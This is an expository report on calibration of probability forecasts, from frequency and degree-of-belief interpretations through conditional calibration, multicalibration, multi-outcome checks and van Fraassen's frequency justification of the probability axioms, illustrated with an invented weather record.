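# Conditional calibration: how frequencies of events test and support subjective probabilities

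## Forecasts, outcomes and two meanings of probability

A weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow. A dry day would refute the forecast "it will rain", but one day's weather cannot refute a forecast of 70%. The usual check is to take all the days to which the forecaster gave 70% and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. A forecaster who passes this check at every value is *calibrated*. The same test applies to a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk or a computer program's stated confidence in an answer. Conditional calibration is stricter, because the frequencies must still match the forecasts within each group when the cases are sorted by further information, such as the season.

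Counting rainy days requires a definition of rain. The National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast* defines it as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at any given point in the forecast area, normally within 12 hours. Many listeners understand the forecast differently. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. The choices were rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, and rain in 30% of the region. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists intend. In the four European cities, the most common choice was time. Someone who reads the forecast as a share of time or region assumes that it will rain and is unsure only when or where. Calibration makes sense only on the "days" reading, which allows for no rain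 at all.

The *input* $X$ is the information about a case that the forecaster receives, for example this evening's air pressure. The *outcome* $Y$ equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *forecaster* $f$ is a rule that turns the input into a probability $f(X)$. The rule can be a simulation, a look-up table or, with some idealisation, a person's trained judgement. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, stresses that any such rule leaves out much of the situation. A rain model uses temperature and pressure but not the country's GDP, and two rain models may measure temperature at different places and hours. So the 70% depends on the choice of $X$ and $f$ as well as on the weather.

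### Belief and frequency

What the 70% means is a separate question from how to check it. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 statistics paper by Dawid, treats a weather forecaster's probability as a *subjective probability*, a degree of belief given what the forecaster knows at the time. The traditional way to measure such beliefs is through bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains. A person believes in rain to degree 0.7 if she regards 70 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains and nothing otherwise, and would as readily sell the ticket at that price as buy it. Bets are an imperfect measure because people may hide their real opinions and a euro matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Philosophers therefore tend to talk about the price a person *regards* as fair, whether or not she bets, and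 to count the prize in units of value to her.

Degrees of belief can differ from person to person without anyone having made a mistake, because people have different information and weigh it differently. But they are still constrained. Suppose the same woman believes in rain to degree 0.7 and in a dry day to degree 0.4. She then considers 70 cents a fair price for the rain ticket and 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends 1.10 euros. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets 1 euro back and loses 10 cents whatever the weather does. If her two numbers had added up to 0.9, she would have sold both tickets for 90 cents and then owed 1 euro. She can avoid a sure loss only if the numbers add up to 1.

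Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One can be made against anyone whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms (no probability is negative, a certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add). Conversely, nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose degrees of belief obey the axioms, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as often neglected. Degrees of belief that obey the axioms are called *coherent*. Coherence is a weak requirement because it concerns only how a person's opinions fit together, not whether they fit what happens. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.99 and dry weather 0.01 every day of the year in the Sahara is coherent.

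On the other reading, a probability is a frequency. In its simplest form, the probability of rain in a given set of days is the share of those days on which it rained. This is a fact about the world that anyone with the records can work out. But it describes a set of days, while the forecast was about tomorrow. If we treat tomorrow as a set of one, its rain frequency is either 0 or 1 and cannot be 70%. Philosophers have developed more elaborate frequency theories, and theories of individual risk, partly to address this problem.

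Calibration links the two meanings of probability without merging them. The test compares forecasts, which can be opinions, with counts of what happened. Dawid (2014) points out in *On Individual Risk* that the test never uses the "true probabilities" of the events, so nobody has to believe that tomorrow has a true probability of rain.

Anyone who appeals to frequencies must decide which cases to count. The set of cases used to find a frequency for a single case is its *reference class*, and a single case belongs to many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces this *reference class problem*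 to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. The problem also causes misunderstandings in practice. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

The narrowest reference class, made up of cases that match in every known respect, may contain too few cases to give a useful frequency. Dawid considers a man called Sam and his risk of dying within a year. One can match Sam with other people on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, but each extra fact may change the estimated risk and also shrinks the group, until only Sam is left. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty is not confined to frequency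 theorists. A person who holds that probabilities are degrees of belief, and who wants hers to respect the statistics, still has to decide which statistics to use.

### A thousand days of weather

An invented record of 1,000 days makes these points exact. Each day's place is either coastal or inland, and the air pressure the evening before was either low or high. There are 250 days of each of the four kinds. The input $X$ is the pair (place, pressure), and $Y = 1$ if it rained. It rained on 500 days, spread unevenly over the four kinds.

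Three forecasters work with this record. The *base-rate forecaster* ignores the input and always says 0.5. The *pressure forecaster* uses only the pressure and says 0.7 when it is low and 0.3 when it is high. The *full forecaster* uses both facts.

| Kind of day | Days | Rainy days | Base-rate forecaster | Pressure forecaster | Full forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, low pressure | 250 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
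| Coast, high pressure | 250 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Inland, low pressure | 250 | 150 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Inland, high pressure | 250 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The definition of calibration, in the form that Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give it, is that for every value $v$ the forecaster ever uses,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v) = v.$$

For a finite record, this can be checked by counting. Among all the days with forecast $v$, whatever else is true of them, the share on which it rained must equal $v$.

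All three forecasters are calibrated. The base-rate forecaster says 0.5 on all 1,000 days, and it rained on 500 of them. The pressure forecaster says 0.7 on 500 days, and it rained on 200 + 150 = 350 of those, or 70%. On the other 500 days the forecast is 0.3, and it rained on 100 + 50 = 150, or 30%. The full forecaster says 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 on 250 days each, and it rained on 200, 100, 150 and 50 of those days respectively, which matches the forecasts exactly.

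The match is perfect because the example treats the 1,000 days as the whole population of interest and the forecasts fit the counts. Real forecasters only come close, but some do well enough to show that the standard is realistic. Dawid cites work from the 1970s in which experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

Now take a single coastal day with low pressure. The three forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The counts support all three forecasts, because it rains on half of all days, 70% of low-pressure days, and 80% of low-pressure days on the coast. A fourth forecaster who looked only at the place would say 0.6 and would also be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated forecasters can disagree like this without contradiction, because each forecast corresponds to an average over a different set of days. This is the reference class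 problem again, since each forecaster's choice of input determines which class to use.

The three forecasters differ in how well they distinguish wet days from dry ones. The base-rate forecaster does not distinguish them at all, and anyone who knows the long-run share of rainy days can match that performance. At the other extreme, Dawid imagines a forecaster with a crystal ball who always says 1 or 0 and is always right. Both are calibrated, but they differ in *resolution*, which is how far the event frequencies differ between cases given different forecasts. The base-rate forecaster has none, since every day gets the same forecast. The frequencies are 30% and 70% for the pressure forecaster, and they run from 20% to 80% for the full forecaster.

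Whether the extra resolution is useful depends on the decision. Höltgen illustrates this with an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 1 unit, and being caught without it in the rain means a loss of 3, so carrying it minimises expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. A person who relies on the base-rate forecaster therefore carries an umbrella on all 1,000 days and loses 500 units on the 500 dry ones. Relying on the pressure forecaster leads to the same choices and the same loss, since even its forecast of 0.3 is above the threshold. Only the full forecaster goes below the threshold, with a forecast of 0.2 on the 250 inland days with high pressure. A person who relies on it leaves the umbrella at home on those days and gets wet on 50 of them, losing 150 units instead of the 200 they would have lost by carrying it. This reduces the total loss to 450.

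If each of the two mistakes carries a loss of 1 unit, the threshold moves to 0.5. The pressure forecaster now reduces the total loss from 500 to 300. The full forecaster does no better, because its added detail never changes a decision.

Calibration helps even with the least informative of the three forecasters, because each person could have worked out her total cost beforehand from the forecasts alone. With the original costs, the pressure forecaster's numbers imply 500 × 0.3 + 500 × 0.7 = 500 units for carrying the umbrella every day, which matches the actual cost. According to Höltgen, the point of having probabilities at all is that people can use calibrated forecasts to work out how many events of a given sort to expect, though not which ones.

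A forecaster who says 0.9 at low pressure and 0.1 at high pressure can be informative without being calibrated. These forecasts sort the days into the same two groups as the pressure forecaster's, so they carry the same information, but it rained on only 70% of the days marked 0.9. Anyone who believed the 0.9 would expect 100 more rainy days in that group than there were. A listener with access to the record can easily correct this by reading "0.7" whenever the forecaster says "0.9", which Dawid reports as a common suggestion. Relabelling would not help with the base-rate forecaster, who gives the same number every day and so doesn't distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

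So neither calibration nor informativeness guarantees the other. Calibration also leaves two larger questions open. Someone planning a walk on the coast next Tuesday, with the pressure low, can choose from three forecasts, each calibrated over hundreds of other days. How does a condition on frequencies across a whole group of cases bear on one opinion about one case?

The other difficulty is that we counted only days whose weather was already on record. Suppose every low-pressure day next year occurs inland. If inland weather continues as before, it will rain on only 60% of the days when the pressure forecaster says 0.7, and a forecaster who was perfectly calibrated on the recorded days will no longer be calibrated. Why, then, should forecasts that matched the frequencies in checked cases also match them in unseen ones?

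## What conditional calibration requires

The old record already shows why the pressure forecaster does poorly in a year of inland weather. It forecast 0.7 on low-pressure days, and it rained on 70% of them overall, but on 80% of the coastal ones and 60% of the inland ones. Ordinary calibration misses this difference because it compares a forecast with the frequency of rain over all the days that share that forecast. Stricter conditions make the comparison within smaller groups of days.

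### From one average to every forecast value

The weakest condition compares two numbers, the overall frequency of the event and the average forecast:

$$E[Y] = E[f(X)].$$

Here $E$ stands for the average over the population. Since $Y$ is either 0 or 1, its average is the share of cases in which the event happens. Even the forecaster that predicts 0.9 at low pressure and 0.1 at high pressure passes, because its forecasts average 0.5 and it rained on half the days. *Panprediction* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which two inputs are equally common and the event always happens at the first and never at the second. A forecaster that predicts 0 at the first and 1 at the second is as wrong as possible every time, but its forecasts average 0.5, which is exactly how often the event happens.

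Calibration rules this out by demanding agreement at each forecast value:

$$E[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X).$$

This is the earlier definition in shorter notation, with the bar meaning "among cases that share". Gopalan and Hu explain it with an imaginary second record, which keeps each day's forecast but replaces the real weather with the toss of a coin that lands on "rain" with the forecast probability. A forecaster is calibrated exactly when the pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution in both records, so someone who sees only those pairs can't tell real weather from coin tosses. The forecaster who says 0.9 fails because the coin would give about 450 rainy days out of 500, while the real record has 350.

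Medical statisticians also use a condition between these two, which *Calibration* (Van Calster et al., 2019) calls weak calibration. An examiner fits a straight line that predicts the log-odds of the event, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, from the log-odds of the forecast. The condition holds if the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. For the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1, the slope is about 0.85/2.20, or 0.39. But with three or more forecast values, this test can miss errors, because the frequencies can lie above the line at some values and below it at others while the slope is still 1.

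### Adding side information

Let $G$ be some side information, meaning facts about a case, beyond the forecast itself, by which an examiner sorts the cases. A forecaster is calibrated given $G$ if

$$E[Y \mid f(X), G] = f(X).$$

The event's frequency must match the forecast probability among cases that share both that forecast and a value of $G$. $G$ can be one of the forecaster's inputs or something the forecaster never received.

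If the examiner sorts the pressure forecaster's days by place as well as forecast, they fall into four groups. On the coast, it rained on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.7 and 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.3. Inland, it rained on 60% and 20% of those days, so the forecast doesn't match the frequency of rain in any of the four groups. In the coin-toss picture, an observer who can also see the place has evidence that the weather differs from the coin tosses, because the coin would give about 175 rainy days among the 250 coastal days with a forecast of 0.7, and there were 200.

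In econometrics, Tsyplakov (2015) calls this condition conditional auto-calibration in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*. Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, uses "conditional calibration" in an unrelated sense, to evaluate statistical procedures such as a method for computing 95% intervals for an unknown quantity. Such a method is calibrated if its interval contains the quantity in 95% of repeated samples. This report uses the phrase only for probabilities of events.

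Calibration given $G$ implies calibration given anything coarser. Side information $H$ is coarser than $G$ if anyone who knows $G$ can work out $H$, as one can work out "coast" or "inland" from the name of the weather station. The proof needs only the law of iterated expectations, according to which the average of a group equals the weighted average of its subgroups' averages:

$$E[Y \mid f(X), H] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid f(X), G]\,\big|\, f(X), H\big] = E[f(X) \mid f(X), H] = f(X).$$

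The first equality is the law. The next holds because we assume the forecaster is calibrated given $G$, and the last holds because all the cases being averaged have the same forecast. For example, if it rains on 70% of the days marked 0.7 at every coastal station, then it rains on 70% of the days marked 0.7 on the coast as a whole, however many days each station contributes. If $H$ contains no information, the result is ordinary calibration. Averaging over all the forecasts then gives $E[Y] = E[f(X)]$.

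The converse does not hold. The pressure forecaster is calibrated overall but miscalibrated in every pile, because errors in opposite directions cancel. How well they cancel depends on the mix of places. If a share $w$ of the low-pressure days are coastal, it rains on a share $0.6 + 0.2w$ of all low-pressure days, which equals the forecast of 0.7 only when $w$ is one half. The record has that mix, but in a year of only inland weather $w = 0$, and it rains on a share 0.6 of the low-pressure days.

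Adding the forecaster who looks only at the place, and says 0.6 on the coast and 0.4 inland, completes the comparison.

| Forecaster | Average agreement | Calibrated | Given place | Given pressure | Given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.9 or 0.1 by pressure | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Base-rate | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Pressure | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Place | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
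| Full | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

So the conditions cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Neither place nor pressure can be worked out from the other, and a forecaster can be calibrated given either one without being calibrated given the other.

### Many groups at once

An examiner who wants to sort by place, pressure, season and a dozen other facts soon has piles with one day in each, which is the reference class problem in a new form. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a compromise called *multicalibration*. Choose a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$. Then require that

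$$\big|\,P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v,\ X \in S) - v\,\big| \le \alpha$$

for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every forecast value $v$. The formal definition excuses a small fraction of each group, since some forecast values may occur there too rarely to check. The groups can be anything that a rule can pick out from the data, for example all cases with a certain combination of four recorded attributes. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of question topics. If medicine is one of the groups, then a predicted risk that a language model's answer is false should hold up, on average, on medical questions taken by themselves.

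Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were worried about discrimination. Suppose the members of a disadvantaged community repay loans less often than other people, and a lender's program assigns every member a probability of repaying equal to the community's average rate. The program is perfectly calibrated within the community, yet the lender turns away members who would have repaid. Multicalibration prevents this only if the data are enough to identify those members and whoever chose the collection $\mathcal{C}$ included them as a group.

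A less demanding requirement, called multiaccuracy, is that the average forecast match the frequency in each group, "without conditioning on the predicted values", as *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes it. Multiaccuracy and ordinary calibration together do not guarantee multicalibration. Suppose the weather record is changed so that, at high pressure, it rained on 50 coastal days and 100 inland days instead of the reverse. The pressure forecaster is still calibrated, since it still rained on 150 of the 500 days marked 0.3. Its group averages are now right as well, because it rained on 250 of the 500 days in each place and its forecasts average 0.5 in both. But on the coast it rained on 80% of the days marked 0.7 and 20% of those marked 0.3, while inland it rained on 60% and 40%. The forecasts are therefore too close to 0.5 on the coast and too far from it inland, and neither the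 overall check nor the group averages can detect this.

The combination of calibration and multiaccuracy is still useful, partly because it takes less data to achieve. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) proves that, when the collection of groups is not too large, the number of examples needed to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for multicalibration. At an error of 0.01, that means a tenth as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Achieving this rate requires partly randomising the forecasts, since a fixed rule needs about $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ examples.

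Multicalibration also has a gap, because it does not guarantee calibration on overlaps between groups unless the collection includes those overlaps. Suppose it rains on 70% of coastal days with low pressure and inland days with high pressure, but on 30% of coastal days with high pressure and inland days with low pressure. If these four kinds of day are equally common, it rains on half of all coastal days, and the same is true of inland, low-pressure and high-pressure days. A forecaster that always says 0.5 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated over those four broader groups, even though it is off by 20 percentage points on every kind of day. If the collection also included "coastal days with low pressure", the forecaster would no longer be multicalibrated.

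The way researchers measure calibration error can also hide errors in rare groups. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes within each group and each narrow range of forecasts, and takes the largest total. In the original record, with coast and inland as the groups, the pressure forecaster's error is 25 days (for instance, its 0.7 forecasts on the coast predicted 175 rainy days, and 200 occurred). A group of ten days with forecasts too low by 0.5 would have a total of only 5 days. Gopalan and Hu similarly note that patients with an unusual medical history may be too few to affect a model's overall calibration error much, but a doctor still shouldn't rely on the model for those patients.

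### Every input

The strictest condition is pointwise calibration, which requires for every input $x$ that

$$f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x].$$

Pointwise calibration is calibration given $G$ when $G$ is the input $X$ itself. Fixing $X$ also fixes the forecast, so there is no need to condition on the forecast separately. By the proof above, a pointwise calibrated forecaster is also calibrated given anything that can be computed from $X$. It is therefore multicalibrated, with a tolerance of zero, for every collection of groups defined by the inputs.

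Ordinary calibration is weaker than conditional calibration because different inputs can receive the same forecast. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes, in medical terms, the risk among people with the same predictors from the risk among people with the same prediction. If no two inputs shared a forecast, the two conditions would be the same. The full forecaster has a different number for each of the four kinds of day, so it could be calibrated in the original record only if it was right about each kind.

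Checking every input is easy with four kinds of day and 250 days of each, but it is hopeless with realistic inputs because hardly any two cases match exactly. Medical researchers call pointwise calibration "strong calibration", and Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) subtitled their abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* "strong calibration occurs only in utopia".

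Pointwise calibration still depends on the choice of $X$. Suppose it rains on 90% of coastal low-pressure days when the wind blows from the sea and on 70% when it blows from the land, with both winds equally common. The full forecaster's 0.8 is exactly right given its inputs, which don't include wind direction, but anyone who also knows the wind direction should use 0.9 or 0.7 instead.

### Calibrated relative to what?

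Tsyplakov builds a theory around situations like the wind example, in which two parties have different information. The forecaster produces the probabilities and the examiner judges them. For example, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes forecasts of inflation one year ahead. An outside examiner doesn't know everything the bank's staff knew and has to rely on material such as official statistics published before the forecast.

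The examiner should require that $E[Y \mid f(X), G] = f(X)$, which treats the forecast $f(X)$ as a further piece of information alongside the examiner's own, $G$. Suppose an examiner of weather forecasts knows only the place, and it rained on 60% of coastal days. The full forecaster knows more and says either 0.8 or 0.4 on the coast. It rained on 80% of the coastal days marked 0.8 and on 40% of those marked 0.4, so the forecaster passes. If the examiner instead required the forecast to equal $E[Y \mid G]$, the frequency given the examiner's information alone, the forecaster would fail because it knows more than the examiner and so never says 0.6. Tsyplakov proves that any forecast that is exactly right for some body of information passes the test of every examiner whose information is part of that body.

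*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines the term differently. There, a forecast is calibrated with respect to an information set if it equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given that set. For a single event, this means $f(X) = E[Y \mid G]$. A claim that a forecaster is "calibrated with respect to" certain information can therefore refer to either definition.

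An examiner who knows something the forecaster does not can reach a different verdict. The pressure forecaster is exactly right given the pressure, but an examiner who also knows the place will find it miscalibrated. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the examiner is judging. Tsyplakov recommends taking forecasts at face value and ignoring where they came from, in which case the examiner may use the place. But Tsyplakov adds that an examiner may judge a forecaster's rationality only by information the forecaster is known to have had. Someone who had no way of learning the place made no error of reasoning in saying 0.7, though a listener who does know the place should still not act on the 0.7 without adjusting it.

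The side information must also have been available when the forecast was made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine rain forecasts for ten winter days in two cities, issued a year ahead. The forecast is 0.8 every day for city A and 0.2 every day for city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's dry days were just as dry as B's but had much higher forecasts of rain. She is grouping the days by outcome, which was not known when the forecasts were made. With $G = Y$ the condition becomes $f(X) = Y$, which only a forecaster who knows every outcome in advance can meet. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the example to criticize a fairness rule called balance, which requires the average forecast to be equal across groups among the cases where the event did not happen, and likewise among those where it did.

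### More than two outcomes

If tomorrow can bring rain, snow or dry weather, the forecast is a list of three probabilities. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, work out how the many definitions for this case relate to one another. They leave side information out and consider only forecasts and outcomes. The strictest of their conditions, auto-calibration, requires that among all cases with the same complete list, every outcome happen with its listed frequency:

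$$P(Y = y \mid f) = f(y) \quad \text{for every outcome } y.$$

Here $f$ is the whole list and $f(y)$ is its entry for outcome $y$. This condition is very hard to check because there are so many possible lists. If probabilities come in steps of 10%, there are 11 possible lists for two outcomes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten.

In practice, people check weaker conditions. *Class-wise calibration* takes one outcome at a time and conditions only on the probability forecast for that outcome, so it must snow on 30% of all the days with a 30% forecast of snow, whatever the probabilities of the other outcomes. *Confidence calibration*, which is popular in machine learning, checks only the outcome with the highest probability. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecaster always gives 40% to the first outcome and 30% to each of the other two, while the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%.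 The forecaster satisfies confidence calibration even though the other two probabilities are each wrong by 20 percentage points.

| | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, every day | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Actual frequency | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The top forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the other two are each wrong by 20 percentage points, and the outcome the forecaster rated most likely is not the most common one. Someone using these forecasts to plan a picnic would expect three times as many dry days as there are.

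Class-wise calibration catches this case but can miss others. Resin and colleagues also construct six equally common forecasts that pass both the class-wise and confidence checks. One of the six gives the outcomes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, but the true frequencies after that forecast are 60%, 30% and 10%. The errors at 20% cancel against errors in the other forecasts, as the coastal and inland errors did.

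For a real-valued outcome, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, the forecast is a probability distribution, and the same distribution may never occur twice, so examiners again use weaker conditions. *Threshold calibration* requires that, for each temperature $t$, the forecast probabilities of a temperature of at most $t$ degrees be calibrated in the ordinary sense. The most popular check, *probabilistic calibration*, uses the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each actual temperature fell, and requires these percentiles to be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The forecaster's 90% intervals then contain the temperature on 90% of all days, but not necessarily on 90% of the days with any given forecast. Ziegel (2026), in *Calibration of probabilistic predictions*, gives an example that passes the percentile check and fails auto-calibration. With only two possible outcomes,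 the percentile and threshold checks both reduce to ordinary calibration.

These two checks need ordered outcomes, but rain, snow and dry weather have no natural order. Resin and colleagues therefore distinguish three versions of calibration. Forecasts have *full* calibration if they pass a check under every possible ordering of the outcomes, and *partial* calibration if they pass under at least one. *Average* calibration, defined only for the percentile check, means that the percentiles are evenly spread after averaging over all orderings. Three outcomes have six orderings, but reversing an ordering never changes the result, so three are enough to test full or partial calibration.

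The choice of ordering can decide the result. Suppose that a forecaster uses two lists, each on half of the days.

| | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on half of the days | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual frequency on those days | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Forecast on the other half | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Actual frequency on those days | 30% | 30% | 40% |

With the order rain, snow, dry, the threshold check tests the events "rain" and "rain or snow". Rain is forecast at 40% every day and happens on 40% of days. "Rain or snow" is forecast at 80% on some days and 60% on others, and both forecasts match the frequencies. The forecaster passes, so it is partially threshold calibrated. If snow comes first in the order, the check tests snow by itself. The same forecaster then fails, because it snows on 30% of days whether the forecast is 40% or 20%.

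## Reading forecasts as frequencies in a finite set of cases

The Dutch book argument uses bets, rather than frequencies of events, to show why degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. In *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability*, van Fraassen (1983) set out to derive the same axioms from frequencies. He began with John Venn's idea that a person who gives rain today a probability of 70% has put today into a reference class and estimated that it rains on 70% of the days in that class.

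John Maynard Keynes had asked how people who hold this view choose the reference class, where they get their estimates, and why numbers reached in this way should obey the probability axioms. Van Fraassen thought only the last question was central. Nobody expects a theory of betting to tell people which horse to bet on, so he saw no reason why a frequency theory should tell them which reference class to choose.

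The last question is harder to postpone, as one of his examples shows. A man in Toronto reads in an almanac that about one day in five has some precipitation, and he gives precipitation today a probability of 1/5. Then he looks out at a cold, overcast December day and gives snow a probability of 1/3. Each number may be an accurate frequency for its own class of days, but snow is a form of precipitation, so it can't be more probable than precipitation.

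Strict rules for choosing classes might prevent this, and the philosopher Henry Kyburg tried to write some. Van Fraassen objected that such rules would need a justification of their own, and he looked for one in the way people judge decisions. A decision to go to a play tonight is *reasonable* or not depending on the reviews, the price and whatever else one knows beforehand, and it is *vindicated* or not depending on how good the play turns out to be. A decision is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. The Dutch book argument has this form, with "not losing money" as vindication. Van Fraassen kept the form but replaced the money with calibration because, he reasoned, a frequentist gives probabilities in order to be a reliable guide to actual frequencies.

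### The calibration lemma

Van Fraassen argued that calibration is the right goal for a frequentist by proving that a forecaster who follows Venn's account without error will reach it. Suppose the forecaster assigns each day to exactly one class and always announces the share of rainy days in that day's class. If those shares are correct, the forecaster is calibrated.

The proof is short. The days with forecast $r$ make up certain whole classes $B_1, \dots, B_k$, each with rain on a share $r$ of its days. If these classes contain $n_1, \dots, n_k$ days, the number of rainy days among them is

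$$r n_1 + \dots + r n_k = r\,(n_1 + \dots + n_k),$$

which is a share $r$ of the total.

Suppose a forecaster checks the pressure on the coast but not inland, which divides the record of 1,000 days into three classes. It rained on 80% of the 250 coastal days with low pressure, on 40% of the 250 coastal days with high pressure, and on 200 of the 500 inland days, which is also 40%. The forecaster therefore says 0.4 on 750 days, and it rained on 100 + 200 = 300 of them, or 40%. The lemma holds for any division into classes, which is why the base-rate, pressure, place and full forecasters were all calibrated. But the shares must be correct for the days in question. A forecaster with the right figures for Toronto in general can still be miscalibrated in an unusual year, which van Fraassen attributes to bad luck.

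The lemma covers one event at a time, so it doesn't help with the man in Toronto. He could say 1/5 for precipitation every day and keep his 1/3 for snow on cold, overcast December days. Both series of forecasts could be perfectly calibrated, each with its own division into classes, and his opinions on those December days would still be incoherent.

### Rain, snow and hail

The problem is worse if the examiner checks several events by pooling them. In van Fraassen's example, a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days and gives the same answers every day.

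| Question | Forecast | Days on which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 50 |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 60 |

The forecaster used 0.3 for 200 predictions, of which 60 came true, and 0.5 for 100 predictions, of which 50 came true. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated when the predictions are grouped only by forecast. But the forecaster gives "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", which is absurd. Grouping the predictions by question as well reveals the fault, because the predictions given 0.3 came true 0% of the time for one question and 60% of the time for another. The question is side information, and van Fraassen's definition of calibration conditions on it.

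Van Fraassen could not require calibration in this sense. An opinion about a single day would always fail unless it was 0 or 1, and in a set of ten days no forecast of 0.75 could match the frequency exactly. So he asked only whether an opinion *could* come close to calibration if there were more cases. The extra cases have to resemble the original one. Otherwise, a person who gave both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 1/6 could come close to calibration by adding a thousand tosses of a fair die. Van Fraassen counts two cases as alike if the person assigns the same probability to every attribute in both. Auto-calibration also groups cases this way, by their complete lists of forecasts.

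An opinion is *potentially calibrated* if, for every tolerance $q > 0$, we can imagine enough further cases of this kind, with outcomes that bring every forecast within $q$ of the matching frequency. Van Fraassen's theorems together show that a person's probabilities are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the probability axioms for each single case.

One half of the proof builds a set of imaginary cases whose frequencies match the forecasts. If someone gives rain a probability of 0.62, snow 0.13 and dry weather 0.25, the set can be 100 days with that forecast, of which 62 are rainy, 13 snowy and 25 dry. The forecast for "rain or snow" then matches too, because coherent probabilities add as counts do. When a probability is not a whole number of hundredths, or is irrational, the frequency in a large enough set of days can be as close to it as anyone likes.

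For the other half, suppose that the probabilities break the addition rule by some amount $d$:

$$p(A \text{ or } B) + p(A \text{ and } B) = p(A) + p(B) + d.$$

In any finite set of cases, the four corresponding frequencies satisfy this equation with $d = 0$. The errors of the four forecasts must therefore account for all of $d$, so at least one error is $|d|/4$ or larger in size, whatever happens. (Van Fraassen states the bound as $d$, but his inequality gives only a quarter of that, which is enough for the theorem.) Similar arguments deal with negative probabilities and with events that are certain to happen.

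The man in Toronto fails in the same way. Among days to which he gives both 1/5 for precipitation and 1/3 for snow, snow cannot be more frequent than precipitation, so at least one of his numbers is off by 1/15 or more in every possible world. His choice of classes no longer matters. Van Fraassen concludes that the axioms can do much of what rules for reference classes were once expected to do. A person who gives "rain all day" 0.2 and "dry all day" 0.3 has to give "one or the other" 0.5, and can work that out without a third class.

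This explains why opinions and frequencies obey the same axioms. Potential calibration is equivalent to coherence, so it requires nothing more of opinions. A person who gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 every day is potentially calibrated, because we can imagine a Sahara where it rains that often. Only a count of how often it actually rains there would provide evidence against her forecasts.

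### Forecasts that add up to the number of events

Höltgen works with actual cases throughout. On his definition, forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_d$ are calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i.$$

Rain forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for three days are calibrated if it rains on two of them, because the forecasts sum to two. The forecasts need not be equal, and the events need not be of the same kind. If all the forecasts in the set equal $v$, the condition reduces to ordinary calibration at $v$. If the set is the whole population, it reduces to agreement between the average forecast and the overall frequency. A claim of calibration in Höltgen's sense is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which sets it covers.

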